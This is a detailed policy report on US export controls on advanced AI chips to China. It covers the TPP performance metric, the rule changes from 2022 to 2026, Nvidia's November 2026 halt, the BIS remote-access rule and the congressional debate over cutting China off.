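# Export controls on advanced AI chips and the economic risk of a sudden halt in shipments to China

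## Which AI chips are controlled and how they reach China

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a government licence to sell their most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, decides who gets one. An advanced AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models that is powerful enough to need such a licence. BIS has changed the rules several times, mostly to restrict more chips and once, in January 2026, to allow some sales again. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, said that it was no longer shipping licensed ones to China. Financial Express (2026) noted that the company had not explained why.

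People disagree about what would happen if chip shipments to China stopped. Some expect Chinese developers to fall behind, some expect Huawei to take over a market that the Americans have abandoned, and others warn that a sudden cutoff would crash AI-linked shares and cause a recession. They disagree partly because "stop" can mean different things. China gets its computing power, or compute, by four routes, and a halt on one can leave the other three open.

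### What the chips do and who makes them

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training or running it means doing arithmetic on those numbers, mostly by repeating one small step trillions upon trillions of times: multiply two numbers, then add a third. An AI chip does huge numbers of these steps at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time.

Besides doing arithmetic quickly, the chip has to fetch numbers from memory and exchange results with other chips, because training a large model takes thousands of them working together. Nvidia lists the H100's memory speed as 3.35 terabytes per second and the speed of its links to other chips as 900 gigabytes per second. US rules have at one time or another been based on arithmetic speed, memory speed and link speed. Nvidia has responded by designing chips for China that are weak in whatever the rules covered at the time.

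The Nvidia chips that matter here span four generations, from oldest to newest: the A100, Hopper (the H100, H200 and H20), Blackwell and Rubin. Nvidia has projected that a model that took seven days to train on A100s would take 20 hours on H100s. For running models, Nvidia cites April 2026 benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which a million tokens (word fragments) from one open model cost about 9 cents on an H100 and 2 cents on a Blackwell B200. The two runs used different software, so the chips don't account for the whole gap, but it gives a rough idea of what a buyer loses when Washington permits Hopper and withholds Blackwell.

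The American companies Nvidia and AMD design chips that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures, so a chip could go from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States. The US government still claims authority over these chips under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. The first chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), included a version of this rule for advanced computing.

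An export licence permits a particular sale to a particular buyer. BIS publishes in advance how it will treat each kind of application. A "presumption of denial" means the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open. A change in how applications are treated can matter as much as a change in which chips need a licence.

The licence requirement also covers buyers outside China whose parent company is headquartered there, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS issued guidance on this point on 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the doubt about whether such buyers were covered to the messy withdrawal of another rule. "D:5" is the official label for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

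### How the rules measure a chip

The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP. The definition sits in the technical notes to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The industry customarily counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the speed printed on the datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip can typically process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones because they are less precise, and multiplying by the bit length cancels that advantage. If the results differ between formats, the highest one counts.

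Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the faster version of the chip. According to a note on the datasheet, this figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications, and the speed without it is half as high. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same result. The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold for the strictest controls, which has been 4,800 since 2023.

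The same arithmetic converts larger thresholds into numbers of chips. The rule that BIS released in November 2026 on rented computing power applies once a data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Dividing that by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives 758 chips, or about 95 of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, which agrees with the roughly 750 H100s or H200s reported by Investing News Network (2026). The slower version of the H100, which plugs into an ordinary server slot, has a TPP of about 12,100, so 992 of them would reach the threshold. Anyone who misses the asterisk will get 379 chips instead of 758, and will also wrongly conclude that the H100 is too powerful for the sales that Washington reopened in 2026.

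TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance. Two chips with the same TPP can differ greatly in their memory and their links to other chips, and some of the later disputes over what China may buy were about those differences.

### The rules from October 2022 to January 2026

- October 2022: BIS required a licence for chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, and adopted a presumption of denial for most sales to China. The link threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).
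- October 2023: Nvidia had by then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower links that kept them outside the rule. BIS dropped link speed as a test, and both chips needed a licence from then on.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
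- April 2025: The government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, a Hopper chip slow enough to fit under the 2023 limits. That summer it reversed course and agreed to license the chip.
- November 2025: The White House refused to let Nvidia sell the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government.
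- January 2026: BIS put that decision into a rule, with case-by-case review, a cap on volume and testing in the United States. A 25% tariff came alongside it.

The October 2023 revision did the most to shape the present system. Without a test for link speed, BIS needed another way to stop buyers from wiring together a larger number of smaller chips. It chose "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with more modern kinds of transistor. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more falls under the strictest controls if its density reaches 5.92. For example, a small data-centre chip of 300 square millimetres with a TPP of 1,800 has about a ninth of the H100's processing power, but its density is 6, so the same controls apply. For a band of weaker chips, BIS required only advance notice, with 25 days to object. Mondaq's *Higher Fences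 And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) called this a "gray zone".

BIS can also bring controls into force quickly. It announced the revision on 17 October 2023 with 30 days' notice, and Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the deadline. Six days later, on 23 October, the government told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately to the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, according to a company filing reported in Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. Abrupt halts are partly deliberate. When some companies asked for longer notice in future, BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

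The AI Diffusion Rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covered chips and the weights of the most advanced closed AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS abandoned enforcement before that date. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) noted that the older controls on China stayed in place. The AI Diffusion Rule remained on the books, unenforced, until November 2026, although it is usually described as scrapped in May 2025.

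Before Washington blocked the B30A, Trump had hinted that he might accept a Blackwell chip weakened by 30 to 50%, and Nvidia had sent samples to some Chinese customers. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*, drawing on The Information, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that even this reduced chip would be more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best. A month after the block, Washington instead offered the H200, which is from an older generation. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* put its performance at roughly six times that of the H20.

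The January 2026 terms, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), deserve a closer look, since short summaries tend to blur them. Case-by-case review is open to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fit. The exporter must then meet a list of conditions:

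- Exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what American customers have received for use at home. BIS counts from the first US shipment up to the date of the application, so the allowance keeps growing as American sales add up. A maker that had sold a million of a chip at home could send up to 500,000 to China.
- The sale may not delay any order from an American customer, or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for Americans. A lot depends on how strictly BIS reads this, because every H200 for China occupies a production slot that something else might have used.
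- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check a sample of each batch on American soil.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of any users in China and several other countries who will reach the chips over a network.

The tariff is separate from the BIS rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as a parallel measure with the same performance thresholds, and JD Supra (2026) identifies it as a separate action under Section 232, a provision of US trade law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The softer review policy covers only exports from the United States, and a direct shipment from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial. The chip must therefore enter the United States for testing first, which makes it an import, and the government collects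 the 25% tariff before the chip leaves for China.

The rule has the odd side effect of making it harder for a Chinese company to get H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia than for one in Shanghai. BIS reviews applications for the Shanghai data centre case by case, but presumes denial for the Malaysian one. Yet until November 2026, the company could rent time on identical chips in a foreign-owned data centre in Malaysia without a licence.

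### Four routes to compute

Licensed sales are the route that Washington can see and count. A BIS licence permits a sale, but either Beijing or Nvidia can still prevent it. After the H200 decision, according to Tom's Hardware, Chinese officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many chips they wanted, and considered making imports conditional on purchases of Chinese chips. A few months earlier, Chinese regulators had steered state-backed buyers away from the H20, and customers cancelled many contracts.

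Diversion means moving controlled chips to a banned buyer through a third country or a front company. There is little doubt that it happens. Tom's Hardware points to banned A100s and H100s in the work of Chinese universities and in start-ups' product documents, and the US Justice Department has indicted several people. The scale of diversion is uncertain because everyone involved has reason to hide it. BIS responded in 2023 by requiring licences for exports to many more countries, generally with a presumption of approval for buyers without a Chinese parent. The aim is more to learn where the chips go than to refuse sales. A halt in licensed sales would not directly affect diversion, but if it raised the price that Chinese buyers will pay, it would presumably make diversion more tempting.

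Remote access means renting computing power from a data centre in another country. The chips never enter China, so controls on shipments to China do not cover them. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that Chinese companies could do this under the earlier rules, including in parts of Southeast Asia. In its 2023 rule, BIS cited reports of Chinese companies using data centres abroad and asked cloud providers what further regulation might work. In May 2025 it warned suppliers to treat the training of AI models for Chinese companies as a red flag. It did not introduce a general licence requirement until its November 2026 rule, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes as covering the provision of computing power as well as shipments. A company that owns its chips can keep using them after a ban, but one that rents can lose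 access as soon as the data centre's owner decides, or is told, to end the contract.

China can also use domestically made AI chips, whose sale no American licence governs. Huawei makes the Ascend series and Cambricon the Siyuan series. As of December 2025, Tom's Hardware judged Huawei's Ascend 910C to be behind Nvidia in raw performance but increasingly serviceable. US rules limit this supply indirectly. The October 2022 rule also restricted the machines that Chinese factories need to produce advanced chips, and Chinese makers are short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data quickly. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules. The warning may deter a bank in Dubai, but it is unlikely to deter Alibaba, which Beijing is urging to buy them.

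A halt on any of these routes would also leave China with the chips it already owns. Nvidia legally sold China the A800 and H800 until October 2023, and the H20 and some H200s after that. Those chips keep working, though they wear out and fall further behind each new generation. Ending licensed sales therefore slows the growth of China's stock of compute but doesn't shrink it. Cutting off rented capacity, however, can take away compute that Chinese companies are already using within a day.

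## How chip shipments to China stopped in 2026

Beijing, Nvidia and the US government each restricted China's supply of American AI chips in 2026. Beijing kept most of the licensed chips out of the mainland. Nvidia then stopped all shipments of licensed chips to China. The US government kept open the licensed sales it had reopened in January, but acted against rented computing power and chip diversion.

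### Beijing's import block

Washington approved more than ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to The Indian Express. The House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed in November that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). According to the committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed licence conditions in early 2026, and Nvidia then collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of them.

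Few of the chips arrived, because Chinese regulators withheld approval for large-scale imports. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in mid-July, although BIS had by then licensed a wider group of buyers. In August, Chinese regulators began granting import licences case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

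About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November, according to a Reuters report cited by The Indian Express. US export rules treat the city as part of China, so chips stored there have already cleared the American control and have only the Chinese one left to clear. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* pointed out that Hong Kong lacks the power to run them. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would draw up to 420 megawatts before any cooling.

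The estimate of 600,000 chips is uncertain. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales covered the whole stock, the average price would be only $4,000 a chip, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet counted much of that stock as revenue, or the estimate is too high.

### Nvidia's halt

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the halt in licensed sales on an earnings call on 17 November. She also said Nvidia had left licensed Hopper products out of the revenue forecast it gives investors. She gave no reason for the halt, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* noted, and did not say whether it was permanent.

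Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has been a prominent advocate of selling chips to China. US authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, over possible chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

On the day of the earnings call, Nvidia announced a new board committee on national security and export controls. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Standard, that the company seemed to want to reassure regulators. Nvidia also had little reason to send more chips, because Beijing was blocking imports and a large stock was already in Hong Kong, and this explains the halt in shipments about as well.

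Chandy Ye, a lawyer who practises in Hong Kong and mainland China, expected the halt to have limited practical effect because Chinese authorities had been steering companies away from the H200 since January. She told AFP that the American rule on remote access, which BIS had released the day before, mattered far more.

### Washington's rule on remote access and diversion

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* is an interim final rule, which means that it binds companies before the public has commented on it. The announcement in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) carries the date of 16 November, but the rule took effect only on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. BIS gives the publication date as 19 November, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms it as the effective date. Several deadlines run from that day:

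- 19 December 2026: Shipments already on their way on 19 November may go ahead under the old rules if they are complete by this date.
- 19 January 2027: Public comments close. Investing News Network gave 18 January, which is exactly 60 days after publication but is a federal holiday.
- 17 February 2027: The 90-day window ends for data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. They need a licence to continue.

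The main provision applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that it knows will give companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. BIS counts only the capacity that Chinese customers can reach, at one site or across linked sites that pool their work. An operator with 10,000 H100s could therefore rent 700 of them to Chinese customers without a licence, but not 800. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule's licence exemption for low-volume orders would have covered more than twice as much.

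BIS has tried to anticipate the obvious ways around the limit. The controls still apply after delivery, so an operator that bought 1,000 H100s to serve Thai banks and later rents them to ByteDance needs permission for the change. Customers from third countries also count if they train models for a Chinese company. Exporters have to ask how the data centre checks who owns or controls its customers, and if the operator won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the Chinese use.

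The one exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest content but do not generate any. ByteDance could keep using rented chips to choose which TikTok videos a user sees, as long as the computing power was used for nothing else and the exporter reported the arrangement to BIS.

BIS set stricter rules for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Advanced AI chips going to these countries need a licence whatever their use, even if no Chinese company is involved. BIS reviews applications case by case and considers, among other things, how effective the country's own export controls are. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless the transaction involves only companies that Washington has approved in advance.

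American-owned operators are exempt from the five-country requirement as long as their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on what they shipped and to whom. WilmerHale points out that the worldwide provision has no exception for American cloud companies. Microsoft could therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with H100s without a licence, but it would need one to rent 800 of them to Tencent.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC. US rules presume that certain logic chips from an advanced production line are controlled data-centre chips unless someone shows otherwise. In some cases, the factory or the packaging company could do this by vouching for the finished product. According to National Law Review, BIS has now closed or narrowed these options for designers that are based in China or some other countries, or have a parent there. The designer itself must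 generally hold "approved" or "authorised" status. Holland & Knight also expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved.

In the rule's preamble, BIS also interpreted an older licence requirement broadly. It said the requirement had always covered chips that someone else buys on a Chinese company's behalf, including chips for a data centre where a Chinese company rents more than half of the total compute. For example, if a Malaysian data centre has 500 H100s and rents 300 to Alibaba, its supplier needed a licence all along under this interpretation, even though the data centre is below 12 million TPP. BIS advised companies in that position to report themselves.

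The legal basis for this is uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules. It had also pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority, but Congress has not passed the bill. BIS has said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, and WilmerHale sees that statement as a sign of disagreement within the government.

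The historian Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, cites estimates that Chinese technology companies get a fifth of their AI compute from capacity rented abroad, and that the share could have reached a third in 2027. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China". But the rule only requires a licence, and BIS will review data-centre applications case by case. On Jordan Schneider's podcast *ChinaTalk*, Peter Harrell, a White House official under Biden, asked whether Trump would direct BIS to grant the licences. If so, the rule could change very little.

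### Nvidia's pause in Southeast Asia and the Megaspeed listing

Nvidia's next halt affected far more than Chinese customers. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that the company had put orders for its most advanced chips on hold in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to Investing News Network's account of the report, one source called the pause a stopgap until the administration explains how to obtain licences. American-owned operators appear to be exempt, but the pause also covers companies that build Nvidia chips into servers. Nvidia had not commented.

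Chips already in the region keep running during the pause, so existing remote access continues. But the pause limits how much new capacity Chinese companies could rent there, and it leaves smugglers with fewer new chips to divert. Governments in the region have reason to cooperate, because the Commerce Department could impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

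BIS had meanwhile acted more directly against diversion by adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List on 23 November. Foreign parties on the list need a licence to receive goods under US export rules, and applications face a presumption of denial. The listing took effect that day, ahead of formal publication on 25 November, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia had put it on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025.

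Another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba and obtains computing capacity for it in Southeast Asia. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted controlled chips (Yeni Şafak, *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*).

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that Megaspeed's listing lacked the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. That would be a serious gap, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS rejects his reading. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, a BIS spokesperson said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

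It is too early to tell whether these measures have reduced diversion. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (Zhao, Wee and colleagues, 2 December) traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers, 28 of them containing banned Blackwell chips, to three companies in China. Nvidia says it followed the rules. Many of the records date from before December 2025, so they show how chips got through under the earlier controls.

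Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, hours before BIS published the Megaspeed listing. President Trump had pressed for his return and said the stock market's fall the week before had "probably" influenced his thinking, according to Times Leader's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Harrell wondered whether the president had also promised Nvidia future export licences, but had no evidence that he had. Huang was more cautious than before in a statement to Congress on 1 December, repeating his opposition to a ban on selling advanced chips to China but adding that "national security must set the boundaries".

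### The position in early December 2026

No report of resumed Nvidia shipments to China had appeared by 3 December, although Zhao and colleagues confirmed on 2 December that the H200 was still legal to export there. According to A&O Shearman, the November rule leaves in place case-by-case review of certain lower-performance chips for China. There is also no report that BIS has revoked any licences it granted. Nvidia could therefore probably resume sales to buyers with valid licences without a new decision from Washington. Nvidia's halt does not bind AMD, whose MI325X qualifies for the same review.

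The H200s in Hong Kong don't depend on Nvidia's decision either. Nvidia no longer has them, and Beijing hasn't allowed them into the mainland. If Chinese regulators changed their minds, several hundred thousand chips could presumably enter while Nvidia's halt was still in force.

Chinese companies that were renting large amounts of compute abroad before 19 November can keep doing so until the 90-day window closes in February. Data-centre operators that carry on without a licence after that risk restrictions on their future supply of American chips.

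## The case for cutting China off

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang on 3 December 2026 about how Nvidia's chips had ended up in China. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said in his opening statement, "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut." Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had never met an American of either party who thought China's military should be able to use American AI against the United States. Both opening statements appear in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

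Supporters of a cutoff argue that a developer's compute limits how good a model it can train and how many people it can serve, and that good models are useful to armies and spies. They say China can't yet make enough good chips of its own, so every American chip it buys, rents or smuggles gives it compute it would otherwise lack and narrows the American lead. The claim about Chinese production matters most, because if Huawei could fill the gap, a ban would cost Nvidia its sales there and change little else.

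### Compute, military use and Huawei's output

David Feith, a former National Security Council official, gave a full version of the argument in June in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). He granted that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend, but said it lacks compute, which he called its "principal chokepoint". Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that develops the Claude models, adds that clever algorithms can't make up for the shortage for long, because finding better ones takes experiments, and experiments take compute. As AI systems do more of the research themselves, the developer with more chips should pull further ahead.

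Anthropic points out that China's armed forces are already buying commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. Anthropic's own Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like it, Anthropic says, Beijing would have had first use of it.

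Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the most sweeping claim. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He had already compared selling the H200 to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", in an interview reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). These comparisons depend on his expectation that AI will soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Someone who expects AI to help armies the way better radar does could still oppose the sales, but would have less reason to accept large economic costs to stop them.

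Feith put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best, and said the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or roughly 1 to 2% of the US total of about 6.9 million. Anthropic cites a different comparison, in which the total processing power Huawei produces equals 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

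These estimates are less independent than they look. Feith took his figures on chip power from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 report by Chris McGuire, a leading advocate of the controls. The figures are also projections, and depend on how many working chips Huawei's suppliers can produce.

Beijing's refusal to let most H200s into the mainland seems inconsistent with a desperate shortage of chips. Feith offered three possible explanations: some officials may want to force Chinese developers onto Huawei chips, others may be holding out for Blackwells, and the developers may already be getting better chips through smuggling and rentals. If the last explanation is right, ending only licensed H200 sales would achieve little.

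Anthropic estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It believes that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but only if it also stops "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. That forecast depends partly on how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI so far. Anthropic also wants a long lead for safety reasons, because if the two countries are close, companies will feel pressure to release models without testing them properly.

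### Disagreements among the hawks

Scott and Warren both want to stop the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but for different reasons. Scott told the hearing that the United States was in a race it had to win, and praised the companies competing in it. Warren also wants to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" at home. She treats the chip sales as a corruption scandal too, citing Nvidia's donations to Trump's inauguration and his White House ballroom. She opposes the sales even though she has warned of a "financial crash from irresponsible debt-financing of AI projects", in a June statement from the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

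Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, holds a view closer to Scott's. He said that testimony from Huang and Nvidia's lawyer showed a disregard for security that had "endangered America's lead in the AI race", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argue that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

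Secretary of State Marco Rubio has a reputation as a China hawk, but his part in the 2026 decisions is less clear. Schneider refers to a failed move by Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent against Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department licensed the H200 sales. That suggests Rubio favours tighter controls, but it is weak evidence of what he would do.

Amodei has a commercial interest in a ban, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they were left short of chips. In a July statement published by Anthropic, he wrote that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal", but he was discussing a proposed ban on Chinese models, not chips. However, Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), so he is also arguing against one of his own backers.

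### What they want Congress to do

The Trump administration reopened sales of the H20 and then the H200 without a vote in Congress. Many hawks have concluded that the president has too much discretion. On Schneider's podcast, McGuire and Peter Harrell discussed laws that would require BIS to deny licences. These laws could also limit the approvals that Harrell fears will undermine the November rule.

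Congress has four main bills before it:

- **AI Overwatch Act:** This would block sales of chips of Blackwell's class to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in data centres abroad. As introduced, it would have given Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and a chance to block them by joint resolution, as Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. But the president can veto a joint resolution, so that power would rarely stop one who wanted the sale.
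- **Chip Security Act:** The Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- **MATCH Act:** This covers the machines that make chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allies would have 150 days to bring their rules into line with Washington's, according to VietnamPlus' *Châu Âu lo ngại tác động từ dự luật của Mỹ*. After that, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies. An earlier version would have banned servicing of restricted machines that China already has, but the current one requires American permission instead.
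- **Remote Access Security Act (RASA):** This would treat renting out controlled chips as an export, which would settle the doubts about BIS's authority over cloud services. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to alimcforever's *Nvidia, China and the Weaponisation of “National Security”* (2026), and it has been waiting in Scott's own committee ever since.

The AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts were close to becoming law on 4 December. Eastland reported that Scott had approved adding them to the annual defence bill shortly before he opened the hearing, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would probably have to sign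 this one because he wants the military spending in it. RASA was not part of the package, although the AI Overwatch Act partly overlaps with it.

The package's main ban covers Blackwell-class chips, which Trump says he doesn't want to sell to China anyway. BIS could apparently still license the H200, so the ban is narrower than Warren's summary of the first part of the package, "Don't send chips to China". Warren and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had asked for much more in March. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they urged Lutnick to consider suspending every active licence for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

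Feith thinks chipmaking machines may matter even more than chips, because China can use a machine to make chips for years. He argued that American controls on machines can't fully work as long as Dutch and Japanese companies keep selling and servicing theirs. The controls also need cooperation from governments that don't want American law applied to their companies. On 4 December, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act unnecessary. The Dutch machine maker ASML gets about 20% of its revenue from China.

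New laws will also need enforcing. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Yet in June BIS was on course to add fewer names to its Entity List than in any year for a decade. Anthropic wants bigger enforcement budgets, and McGuire wants chip companies to face compliance standards like those for banks. He also wants the US government to at least see any purchase of AI chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, anywhere in the world. Otherwise, he told ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, smugglers will move from Malaysia to somewhere like Nepal.

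### Who would buy the chips instead

The hawks' simplest answer to the complaint that a ban would cost American companies billions is that AI chips are scarce. Nvidia depends on a limited supply of factory capacity and memory, so if it can't sell to Alibaba, the next American customer in the queue gets its chips sooner. Senator Banks's earlier bill, the Gain AI Act, would have given American companies first refusal on chips meant for China. Nvidia led the lobbying that kept it out of the 2025 defence bill.

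The scarcity argument has limits. If American customers would buy every chip, a right of first refusal should make a ban unnecessary. It is also odd that Nvidia fought so hard against a bill that, on this view, would have cost it almost nothing. Perhaps it expected the shortage to end, or Chinese customers to pay more. A shortage protects Nvidia only while American companies keep spending, and the loss of its Chinese customers would hurt Nvidia most if that spending fell. A shortage of the newest chips also doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay full price for older Hopper ones.

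Feith also makes an argument that doesn't depend on scarcity. He says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is the wrong thing to measure, because Chinese cloud companies that get American chips can use them to compete with American cloud companies elsewhere. Anthropic similarly argues that if American chips meet China's needs at home, Huawei and Alibaba can put older chips into data centres abroad. This is at least a partial reply to the worry that a ban would give Huawei a protected market.

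### Renting versus banning

Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis calls himself a hawk and supports the MATCH Act, but he thinks RASA is a serious mistake. In a podcast with Schneider and Nanos, recorded just after Huang resigned in November, he argued that the United States should give China as little compute as Beijing will tolerate, and keep control of it. Chinese companies would rent it from American cloud companies outside China. The American companies would earn the profit, and Washington could "turn it all off" in a crisis.

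Patel doesn't think cutting China off completely is realistic. American AI servers contain Chinese components, and China would have little reason to keep supplying them if it had no access to American chips, even by rental. Cutting off rentals would also make smuggling more attractive and push more money towards Chinese chipmakers.

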